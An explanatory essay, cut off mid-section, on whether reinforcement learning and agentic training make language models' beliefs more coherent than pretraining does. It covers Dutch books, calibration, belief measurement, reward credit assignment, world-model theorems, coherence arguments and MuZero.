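# Whether reinforcement learning and agentic training make AI beliefs more coherent than pretraining does

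## What coherent beliefs are and how training can act on them

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. They then train many models further, using rewards to reinforce whatever behaviour completes a task. These tasks, such as fixing software, searching the web or running a machine, increasingly take dozens of steps. Researchers disagree about whether this later training makes a model's beliefs more consistent with one another than text prediction does.

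Suppose an agent, a language model that issues commands and reads their results, is repairing a server. At step 3 it runs a clean-up command and proceeds on the assumption that an old configuration file is gone. At step 40 it writes a start-up script that loads the same file, although nothing in between has suggested that the file came back. The server fails to start, so the agent loses its reward. Whether enough training on such repairs would remove the contradiction depends on what "belief" means for such a system and on which parts of the agent's behaviour the reward affects.

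### Three ways for beliefs to agree

A system's beliefs are coherent when they agree with one another by the rules of logic and probability. Coherence at a time concerns beliefs held at the same moment. Suppose an agent gives 0.7 to "the file is gone" and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 to "the file is still there". These probabilities add up to 1.2 when they should add up to 1. If the agent bet at these probabilities, it would pay 1.20 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if the file is gone and one that pays 1 if it is still there. Only one ticket can pay out, so the agent would lose 0.20 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution fits all of them.

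*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's answers, per unit staked. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return landing in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to 3.3 percentage points less than the third, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

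Beliefs are coherent over time if they change only as the evidence warrants, so a change of mind between step 3 and step 40 is not in itself a fault. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the file being gone, then reads a directory listing that still shows it. Listings on this server are sometimes out of date, and they show a missing file 20% of the time and an existing one 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier probability by the chance of seeing the file listed in that case, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "gone" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "there". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the agent's probability that the file is gone should fall to 0.18/0.27, or about 0.67. Dropping to 0.1 would be an overreaction to the listing, and drifting to 0.1 without reading anything relevant would also be incoherent.

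*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests for the cruder kind of failure with a game of twenty questions. The model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. It counts as inconsistent if two answers in the same dialogue cannot both be true.

Belief-action agreement means choosing the action that is best given the belief. Suppose restoring the file from a backup takes 10 minutes, while starting the server when the file is missing wastes 60. Restoring is the better choice whenever the probability that the file is gone exceeds 10/60, about 0.17. An agent that puts the probability at 0.67 and skips the restore accepts an expected loss of 40 minutes to save 10. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses this arithmetic to build test cases. The payoffs in a prompt set the threshold, and the belief is the average of five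 answers from a separate conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs. Such a test checks only whether the action fits the belief, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's probabilities are coherent or reasonable.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherent beliefs need not be true. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, and who is coherent whatever one asks about. But fully accurate probabilities are always coherent, and incoherent ones could always be more accurate. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a proof of this by the philosopher James Joyce. The proof uses a measure such as the Brier score, which is the squared distance between probabilities and truth. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards stating the true probabilities.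 The agent's 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.34 if the file is gone and 0.74 if it is there. The coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.32 and 0.72, so it is closer to the truth in either case, without any new information about the file.

If a model is calibrated, about 60% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 60% should turn out true. A calibrated model can still be incoherent. If 60 of 100 files are gone, a model that answers 0.6 to "is it gone?" for every file is calibrated on that question. It is also calibrated on "is it there?" if it answers 0.8 for fifty files, of which forty are there, and 0 for the other fifty. Yet for each of the first fifty files, its two answers sum to 1.4 instead of 1.

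In practice, more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large gain in coherence may come with a small gain in accuracy.

### What counts as a belief

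On the most permissive view, which philosophers call interpretationism, a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it predicts what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests this by asking models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, for instance whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. It then checks whether a single hidden number per case, representing a degree of belief, can predict held-out answers. This number ranked 80 to 95% of answers correctly for the most capable models and did much worse for weak ones.

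Smolin and Wilder also found that about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had just generated. A belief in this sense depends on both the network and the particular run. This matters for agents, since an agent at step 40 is working from the text of the previous 39 steps.

Hofweber and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which a belief is a state that is correct if it is true and mistaken if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake, whereas someone who only imagines it does not. Pretraining selects a network's internal states for predicting text, so a state that misrepresents the world is not a mistake if it predicts the text well. The researchers conclude that purely pretrained models do not in general have beliefs and that norms of coherence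 do not apply to them. Because internet text contradicts itself, a model that learned it faithfully might well assign a probability above 50% to both a claim and its negation. Fine-tuning for truthfulness makes truth the standard for the internal states, so the norms of coherence then apply.

This settles, at most, which models ought to be coherent, not which ones are. The criterion also fits agentic training awkwardly, because a reward for a working server is not a reward for truthful statements. Hofweber and colleagues worry that even human raters reward what they believe is true, which may differ from what is true. They were more restrictive about belief change, holding that norms such as Bayes' rule did not yet apply to language models because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. When an agent runs a command and reads the output, that output is at least a good candidate.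 The permissive sense is enough for asking whether training makes beliefs agree, provided one can measure the beliefs.

### Measuring belief

The direct way to measure a model's degree of belief in a claim p is to ask it for a probability. A variant from Hofweber and colleagues uses the model's next-word predictions instead. It divides the probability of assenting to "Is it the case that p?" by the probability of either assenting or dissenting. If "yes" gets 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and evasions get the rest, the model's degree of belief is 0.75.

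In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero under probability theory, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The sums came out above zero whenever they had more plus terms than minus terms, the same pattern that psychologists find in people. Pulling every answer towards 0.5 would produce this pattern, because the extra plus term then adds an amount that no minus term cancels. Larger models deviated less. Zhu and Griffiths suspected that next-word training was the cause, but they didn't compare a purely pretrained model with a further-trained version of it, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

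Current models do better, at least on a related test, though it differs too much from the 2024 test to measure progress between them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records, such as the past reports of a news source. In separate conversations, he asked how likely a claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful or careless. The other answers together imply a value for the first. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 percentage points of that value on average, while some other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherence. The test had 90 items, too few to rank the middling models reliably.

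Stated probabilities are a flawed measure of belief because they depend on wording. Andrews and Sarkar found that details irrelevant to the forecast could make a model's answers ten times as incoherent, which is evidence against the idea that each answer simply reports a fixed belief.

A model's beliefs can be inferred from its choices instead of its stated probabilities. An experimenter varies the odds of a bet, or the threshold at which the model should act, and infers the belief from the point where the choice changes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly always have a single switch point, close to the probability they state. But choices also depend on attitude to risk. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision as a threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet, and weaker models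 often needed a higher degree of belief before they would bet. This might be an inconsistency or caution about losing.

Researchers can look for beliefs in a model's internal activations rather than its output by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones. The probe may instead learn to detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that such probes can fail even on negated sentences, which makes them poorly suited to checking whether a model's beliefs about A and not-A are consistent. Better training examples help. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes earlier probes that seemed to respond to how likely a statement was, or to whether the model was complying with an instruction,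 and a new probe that avoided both problems.

### What each stage of training scores

Pretraining scores the probability that the model gave to each next token (a word or part of a word) in every document. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same score to a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the version that first made chatbots usable, a second model trained on human preferences scores the whole response. Training for reasoning often uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct; a process reward scores the individual steps. Agentic training extends RL to tasks in which the model acts and sees the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a typical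 agentic episode at 10 to more than 100 turns, often with hundreds of thousands of tokens and a single reward at the end. In the server example, that reward would be 1 if the server starts and 0 if it does not.

None of these scores compares two of the model's beliefs, so any coherence that results is a by-product. The strength of the pressure towards coherence depends on how the algorithm spreads a reward over an episode.

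A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight repairs succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same weight. A successful repair therefore reinforces both its careful diagnosis and any false assumption that happened to do no harm. In a failed repair, as Zhang puts it, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

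Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for a single action is about a hundred times noisier in a 100-turn episode than in a single-turn task. Over enough episodes, training should still weaken assumptions that tend to make the repair fail. But the reward puts no systematic pressure on a contradiction that never affects the outcome. Process rewards help by crediting steps separately, though someone then has to decide what makes a step good.

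### Where the views part

There are three competing views about which kind of training makes beliefs more coherent. The first is that long tasks make an agent's beliefs consistent, because an agent whose beliefs at step 40 contradict its beliefs at step 3 fails too often to earn much reward. The second is that this pressure exists only in the domains the reward covers, so an agent could track files perfectly and still hold contradictory opinions about medicine. The third is that pretraining does more than reward to make beliefs coherent, because prediction scores a model's probabilities directly, while reward affects them only through the actions they lead to.

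The views differ on four questions that experiments can address. The first is whether rewarding good decisions improves the beliefs behind them or only the decisions. The second is whether current models act on what they believe. The third is whether models stay coherent as tasks grow longer, or whether more of the error then comes from variation between repeated attempts (error-incoherence). The fourth is whether any coherent beliefs that training produces carry over to tasks it never included.

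## The argument that long tasks force beliefs to agree

According to this argument, an agent's later steps in a long task rely on beliefs it formed earlier. When those beliefs contradict each other, some of the agent's actions undo others and the task fails. Failure lowers the reward, and reinforcement learning makes low-reward behaviour less common. Training on long tasks should therefore remove contradictions, even though the reward does not measure beliefs directly.

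Each step of the argument holds in the server repair. An attempt earns no reward if the start-up script loads the file that the agent assumed was gone. In other attempts, the agent happens to write down what it deleted or reread its earlier commands before writing the script, and those attempts succeed more often. Training strengthens these habits over thousands of repairs.

Short tasks put much less pressure on beliefs to agree, because they seldom require a model to act on two contradictory beliefs. A chatbot that gives a probability of 0.7 to "the file is gone" in one conversation and 0.5 to "the file is still there" in another never has to act on both. An agent that holds both beliefs during a single repair has to act on both in the same task.

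An agent's beliefs can become consistent without anything checking them all at once. The post *Agency and Coherence* quotes a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, makes this point. In his example, an agent pays five apples for something on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. Training that removes such losing sequences makes small parts of the agent consistent with neighbouring parts. Enough local consistency adds up to overall consistency, much as a long calculation stays correct if every line follows from the one before.

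### How errors compound

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows why length matters. Suppose each step has a probability e of a contradiction that ruins the task, these errors are independent, and the agent never recovers from one. An episode of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. The table shows how much an agent with e = 1% gains by halving its error rate.

| Steps (n) | Success at e = 1% | Success at e = 0.5% | Gain (percentage points) |
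|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

The same improvement raises the success rate almost fifty times as much at 100 steps as at one. On much longer tasks the gain shrinks again, because almost every episode fails either way. For a small cut in the per-step error rate e, the gain per unit of e on a task of n steps is n(1 − e)^(n−1). This rises at first, because more steps benefit, and peaks at n = −1/ln(1 − e), which is close to 1/e when e is small. With e = 1%, cutting e by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.1 points at one step, 3.9 points at 100 steps and less than 0.01 points at 1,000.

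The effect on GRPO is similar. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so a group of eight attempts that all succeed or all fail leaves the model unchanged. With e = 1%, about 8% of groups contain both outcomes when the task has one step, 97% when it has 100 and 5% when it has 500. The most useful task length grows as the agent improves, and is near 1,000 steps when e = 0.1%. In this model, the pressure towards coherence lasts only if developers keep lengthening the tasks.

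Real agents can recover from errors, which changes these numbers. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of its contradictions before they do harm, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, and halving its original error rate adds only about 5 points. Catching a contradiction may require coherent beliefs, since the agent has to notice that a directory listing conflicts with what it assumed. But an agent can also avoid the failure by listing the directory before every use of a file, without relying on anything it believed at step 3.

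Errors may also be concentrated in some tasks. If the agent has a 2% error rate per step on half of the tasks and makes no errors on the rest, its average is still 1%. But it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, and halving its error rate raises that by 12 percentage points instead of 24.

Being consistent can also take more time. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares a perfectly coherent agent with one that is incoherent on 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time over each. The faster agent wins a race more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because its chance of completing 68 steps without an incoherent one is 0.99^68, just above one half. Rewarding speed could therefore favour some incoherence on tasks of moderate length.

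### What an agent needs from its history

An agent that can't see the full state of its environment has to base its choices on its history of actions and observations. A result from control theory shows that the agent can discard that history and still act optimally if it keeps the posterior, which is the probability of each possible state given the history. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) writes this belief as b_t = p(s_t | h_t), where s_t is the hidden state at time t and h_t is the history up to then. The posterior is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history would improve the agent's predictions or choices.

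In the server example, directory listings show a missing file 20% of the time and an existing one 90% of the time. Suppose their errors are independent. One agent reads a listing that shows the file and then one that doesn't, while another agent reads the same two listings in the opposite order. If both start with a probability of 0.9 that the file is gone, both end at 0.144/(0.144 + 0.009), or about 0.94. Their histories differ but their best next action is the same, so an optimal agent can keep this probability without remembering the order of the listings.

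The posterior is coherent at any given time and over time, so this is a good reason to think coherent beliefs are useful. It doesn't show that a successful agent must have them, because a table that pairs every possible history with the right action would perform just as well without containing any beliefs.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) closes part of this gap. In its proof, an agent bets on whether an event will follow a certain sequence of actions, and some pairs of histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. Suppose the event has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two has to bet the same way after both. It averages 50% success where the best agent gets 80%, a relative shortfall of 37.5%. If such pairs make up a fifth of all cases, an agent that can't distinguish any of them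 has an average shortfall of at least 7.5%, so an agent that does better must distinguish some of them. In the server repair, the screen at step 40 may look the same whether or not the clean-up command ran at step 3. An agent that reliably finishes such repairs without checking again must somehow have retained whether the command ran.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that work in several environments and have to infer from experience which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same point, a near-optimal agent's memory at that point must differ between them. Suppose that every good policy reaches that point, that a wrong action there loses at least 10 units of reward, and that the agent falls at most 1 unit short of the best possible total in either environment. Ignoring discounts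 on later reward, the agent can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in each. The distributions of its memory states in the two environments must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If one action is good enough in both environments, the memory doesn't have to differ. This is close to the idea of value equivalence, that a model of the world only has to be right about what affects reward.

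Both proofs show that competent agents must remember certain distinctions, but not that they must hold coherent probabilities. Nayebi shows that even perfect choices on simple yes-or-no bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below 50%. More varied choices require the agent to distinguish probabilities more finely. If it always chooses correctly between a bet and each of K lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, an observer can recover the bet's probability with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

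In the server repair, restoring the file is the better choice whenever the probability that it is gone exceeds 0.17. If the stakes never change, an agent that gives 0.3 one time and 0.95 another, from the same evidence, restores the file both times and earns the same reward. Training would have to vary the stakes to shape the probability itself.

### Consistency from one step to the next

Some reinforcement learning algorithms compare an agent's predictions with one another. In temporal-difference learning, the algorithm keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each state. After every move it computes r + V(next state) − V(state), where r is the reward for that move. Many versions discount V(next state) slightly. The algorithm then adjusts V(state) to shrink the difference. If the difference is not zero on average, the forecasts made before and after the move disagree about the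 same future.

Suppose an agent repairing a server passes through three states: it has diagnosed the fault, has written the script, and is restarting the server. The only reward is 1 if the server starts, which happens 60% of the time. The algorithm's initial estimates for the three states are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The agent always gets from the diagnosis to the script, so the first two estimates contradict each other. The difference is 0 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for the first move and 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the second. For the restart, it is 0.4 when the server starts and −0.6 when it doesn't, which averages zero. If the algorithm corrects half of each difference, the estimates become 0.7, 0.55 and, on average, 0.6. Another pass gives 0.625, 0.575 and 0.6, and further passes bring all three towards 0.6.

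Coherent beliefs pass the same test. An agent that gives 0.9 to "the file is gone" should give probability 0.27 to the next listing showing the file. If the listing shows the file, the agent's belief falls to about 0.67, and otherwise it rises to about 0.99. The average of these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.9. If the agent could predict that its belief would fall on average, it should already have lowered it.

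John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, explains coherence using the example of a computer's cache, a store of results already calculated. Suppose each number in the cache should be the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell from those entries alone that there is an error. An agent's estimates of value can form a similar cache. In Wentworth's example, a player has ten turns to change a starting number into one that scores well, and chooses among four operations on each turn. The value of holding 23 on a given turn should equal the highest value among the numbers the player can reach next. This condition, a Bellman equation, is the same whatever the final scores are. If it holds throughout the cache and the last entries match the scores, a player who always moves to the highest-valued number gets the best possible result.

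Wentworth adds that this condition is informative only when the agent cares about a distant outcome. If rewards can arrive at every step, any set of values fits some pattern of rewards, so the condition rules nothing out. This supports the emphasis on long tasks with a reward at the end. But Wentworth's account doesn't cover probability or approximation, and a wrong value in the cache does harm only if the player reaches the state it belongs to.

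Temporal-difference learning also doesn't guarantee that a language model's beliefs agree. V is a single number, so two false beliefs don't change it if their effects on the expected reward cancel out. GRPO has no V and no term that compares a forecast at step 3 with one at step 40. When developers do use an algorithm with value estimates, a separate network often produces them, and that network can be consistent even if the model that acts is not.

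### What success at long goals implies

Training might produce coherent beliefs even without such a term, if agents can't succeed at long goals in any other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, where the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. The agent sees the full current state and chooses without randomness. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. They also assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

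Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch its choices can then estimate P, the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method uses goals with two branches. Suppose a clean-up command deletes its target 80% of the time, and the goal involves running it 100 times. With its first action, the agent commits either to at most k deletions or to more than k. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is well below 80 and "at most k" when k is well above it, so the value at which the agent switches reveals the probability. The proof needs a range of such goals because one goal shows only which side of a threshold the probability is on. A set of n simple goals is enough, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything.

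The bound gets tighter as depth increases. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Depth can also compensate for a high failure rate, since an agent with δ = 0.9 still has an error of at most 0.07 at depth 1,001. No bound exists if the agent has to reach every goal with its very next action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal at all such goals, yet the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

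They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents performed well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The extension offers limited support for coherence because its goals concern the true states, and an optimal agent can pursue them by making one informed choice and then acting at random. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might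 not need to know the underlying probabilities.

Even in its original setting, the theorem doesn't show that long tasks produce coherent beliefs. It bounds the error in each probability separately. If a command has three possible outcomes and each estimate may be off by 0.07, the three estimates could sum to 1.2. For rare events, the permitted error can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, it is 0.015. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes the probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan. So the theorem doesn't imply that a language model would state the same probabilities when asked.

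The theorem also applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however developers trained it. A purely pretrained model that succeeded at the same goals would have to encode the same probabilities. The result favours agentic training only if agentic training is what makes models competent at long goals.

### Whether coherence is a force

An older debate is about whether such pressure shapes AI systems' preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The agent would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original fruit and less money. According to coherence arguments, an agent avoids all such losses only if it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values it assigns to outcomes. Some writers concluded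 that advanced AI would pursue goals consistently. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, since even a creature that twitches on the ground could value those exact twitches.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that coherence depends on what an agent wants and believes, not only on whether an observer could rationalise its behaviour. In one example, an assistant buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. If the assistant wanted a good membership at a low price but weighed quality and price inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

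Grace describes three ways such a reason could have an effect: an agent could reform itself, designers or a training process could select for coherence, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. Agentic training is an example of the second, but Grace works out only self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar. She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. In a footnote, she also doubts whether an incoherent creature should necessarily want to reform by its own standards.

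AI Impacts lists conditions for the pressure to work on an agent that has to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its preferences. Reinforcement learning makes most of these conditions easier to meet, because the algorithm changes the agent whether or not the agent notices a problem. The loss must still be large and frequent enough to affect the reward, and long tasks help meet this condition. But most training environments don't target an agent's inconsistencies as a rival trader would. *Agency and Coherence* argues that the pressure there is therefore weaker, though it may still add up over enough training.

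The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a more basic objection in the LessWrong post *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley argues that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A dominated strategy leaves an agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility, but it isn't about dominated strategies.

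One of those axioms, completeness, requires an agent choosing between any two options to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. This person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. They can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley argues that, on some assumptions, this rule never requires them to act against a preference, so the threat of loss gives them no reason to complete their preferences.

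Critics replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term covers any theorem that links avoiding some loss to some kind of consistency. Another critic argued that a trader could exploit the missing preferences by proposing swaps that complete a losing cycle. But an agent that foresees the loss can refuse the last swap. A third reply is that an agent that remembers its past choices and follows Thornley's rule for long enough will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Reward depends only on behaviour, so training might not distinguish such an agent from one whose preferences are complete.

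### From preferences to beliefs

Thornley's objection leaves much of the case for coherent beliefs intact. Thornley accepts that Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, and they constrain an agent's probabilities without requiring complete preferences. Beliefs, unlike preferences, can also be true or false. "The file is gone" and "the file is still there" can't both be true, so if a task depends on both beliefs at the same moment, the agent will rely on at least one false belief. Training that makes an agent more accurate about the things its tasks depend on should therefore make those beliefs more coherent.

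But an agent can avoid the losses without resolving the contradiction, as Thornley's collector can. The agent with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 loses 0.20 for certain only if it buys both tickets. If it remembers the first purchase, it can decline the second and keep both beliefs. The repair agent can learn to list the directory before it writes a script, and the server will then start regardless of what the agent believed at step 3. An outcome reward would reinforce that habit as strongly as it would reinforce a corrected belief.

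## The argument that agents need coherence only in rewarded domains

On this view, reinforcement learning removes only the contradictions that reduce reward. If no rewarded task requires the agent to use two beliefs together, they can continue to contradict each other no matter how long training lasts or how well the agent performs.

An agent that runs a delivery service might send vans over a bridge, which they cross successfully, but tell customers who ask about local roads that the bridge is closed. Its planning is rewarded for fast delivery and its messages for being prompt and polite, so it does well at both tasks. The two beliefs cause trouble only in an episode that needs both. For instance, a customer might ask which way the van is coming and cancel the order because the answer makes no sense.

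Let q be the fraction of episodes that need both of the contradictory beliefs, and c the reward that the agent loses in each such episode. The contradiction then lowers the average reward per episode by q × c. If c = 1, the loss is 0.05 when q is 5% and 0.001 when q is 0.1%. When q = 0, a consistent agent earns the same reward as an inconsistent one.

Even when q is above zero, the agent may learn a workaround, like the repair agent that lists the directory before it writes a script. Suppose that looking up the current route before answering any customer reduces reward by 0.01 per episode. With c = 1, this habit raises expected reward only if q exceeds 1%. An agent that recognises when it needs both beliefs can earn more by looking up the route only in those episodes, while still telling everyone else that the bridge is closed.

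Some philosophers describe human belief in a similar way. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, discusses people who can use information to guide some of their behaviour but not all of it. For example, someone may drive to a friend's house without hesitation but be unable to give directions to it. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that the term "fragment", as philosophers usually use it, does not refer to anything psychological. For the delivery agent, the objection would be that "planning fragment" and "reporting fragment" are only new names for the two behaviours. This doesn't affect the argument about reward, which depends only on the two behaviours and the fact that no reward depends on their agreement.

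### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning research has formalized a closely related idea. Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a model only has to give the right values for the policies and functions the agent will use with it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a function here assigns a number to every state, such as the reward the agent can still expect from that state.

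A model consists of the rewards r(s, a) for taking action a in state s and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of ending up in each next state s′. Given a policy π and a function v, the Bellman operator T works out a value for each state by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here A is the action that π chooses in s, S′ is the next state according to the model, and γ is a discount on later reward. Two models with operators T and T̃ are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

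T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose roadworks on the far side of the bridge send half the vans out by the market and half by the station, and the next customer is 10 minutes away from either. A model in which every van comes out by the market is wrong, but it gives the correct remaining time of 10 minutes. If the agent uses its model only to estimate remaining time, the wrong model is value equivalent to the correct one. If the agent also uses it to estimate the chance of finding a parking space, which is 20% at the market and 80% at the station, the two are no longer equivalent, because the true average is 50% and the wrong model gives 20%.

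Grimm and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage. If a model with limited capacity is trained to predict every transition as well as possible, it may not become exactly value-equivalent, even when it has enough capacity to do so.

The wrong model is still coherent, since its probabilities for the market and the station are 1 and 0. The agent contradicts itself only if it has another source for the same fact, for instance if it tells customers that half of the vans come out by the station. The reward for planning would not correct either belief, because delivery times are the same under both.

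### What MuZero learns

DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known agent that learns a model of this kind. It plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model before acting. Its training scores the model's predictions of rewards, values and action choices, but doesn't require the model to predict what the next board or screen will look like.

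In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play Atari Breakout. They compared the reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. Under the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew towards the longest ones tested, which were 5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the other two games. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that had supplied their training data.

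He and colleagues took every possible sequence of eight actions in the cart game and four in each of the other two, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. In the cart and spacecraft games, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

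MuZero normally plans with the help of a policy network, which has learned which actions the agent tends to choose and steers the search towards them. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model worked only moderately well in the cart game and failed completely in the other two. With the guidance, the search mostly stayed among actions for which the model was accurate. This suggests that the policy network and the model favoured different actions, and that this mismatch did little harm in normal play because the guidance kept it from affecting the search much.

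The experiment supports the view only by analogy, since it measured the accuracy of predicted rewards in small games where every action has a fixed result. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025), a later theoretical paper, traces some of MuZero's errors to the loss used to train its model. It proves that this type of loss, as researchers normally use it, does not always recover the correct model and value function, and it proposes corrections. Better training might therefore make such models more accurate, but it would still score them only on what matters for value.

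Other researchers have trained agents directly for internal consistency. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) adds an update that adjusts an agent's model of its environment and its value function together so that they agree. Ordinary methods change only the value function.

### Chess and Go

Chess offers a more direct test of coherence, because its rules imply that certain positions must have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers ran four checks:

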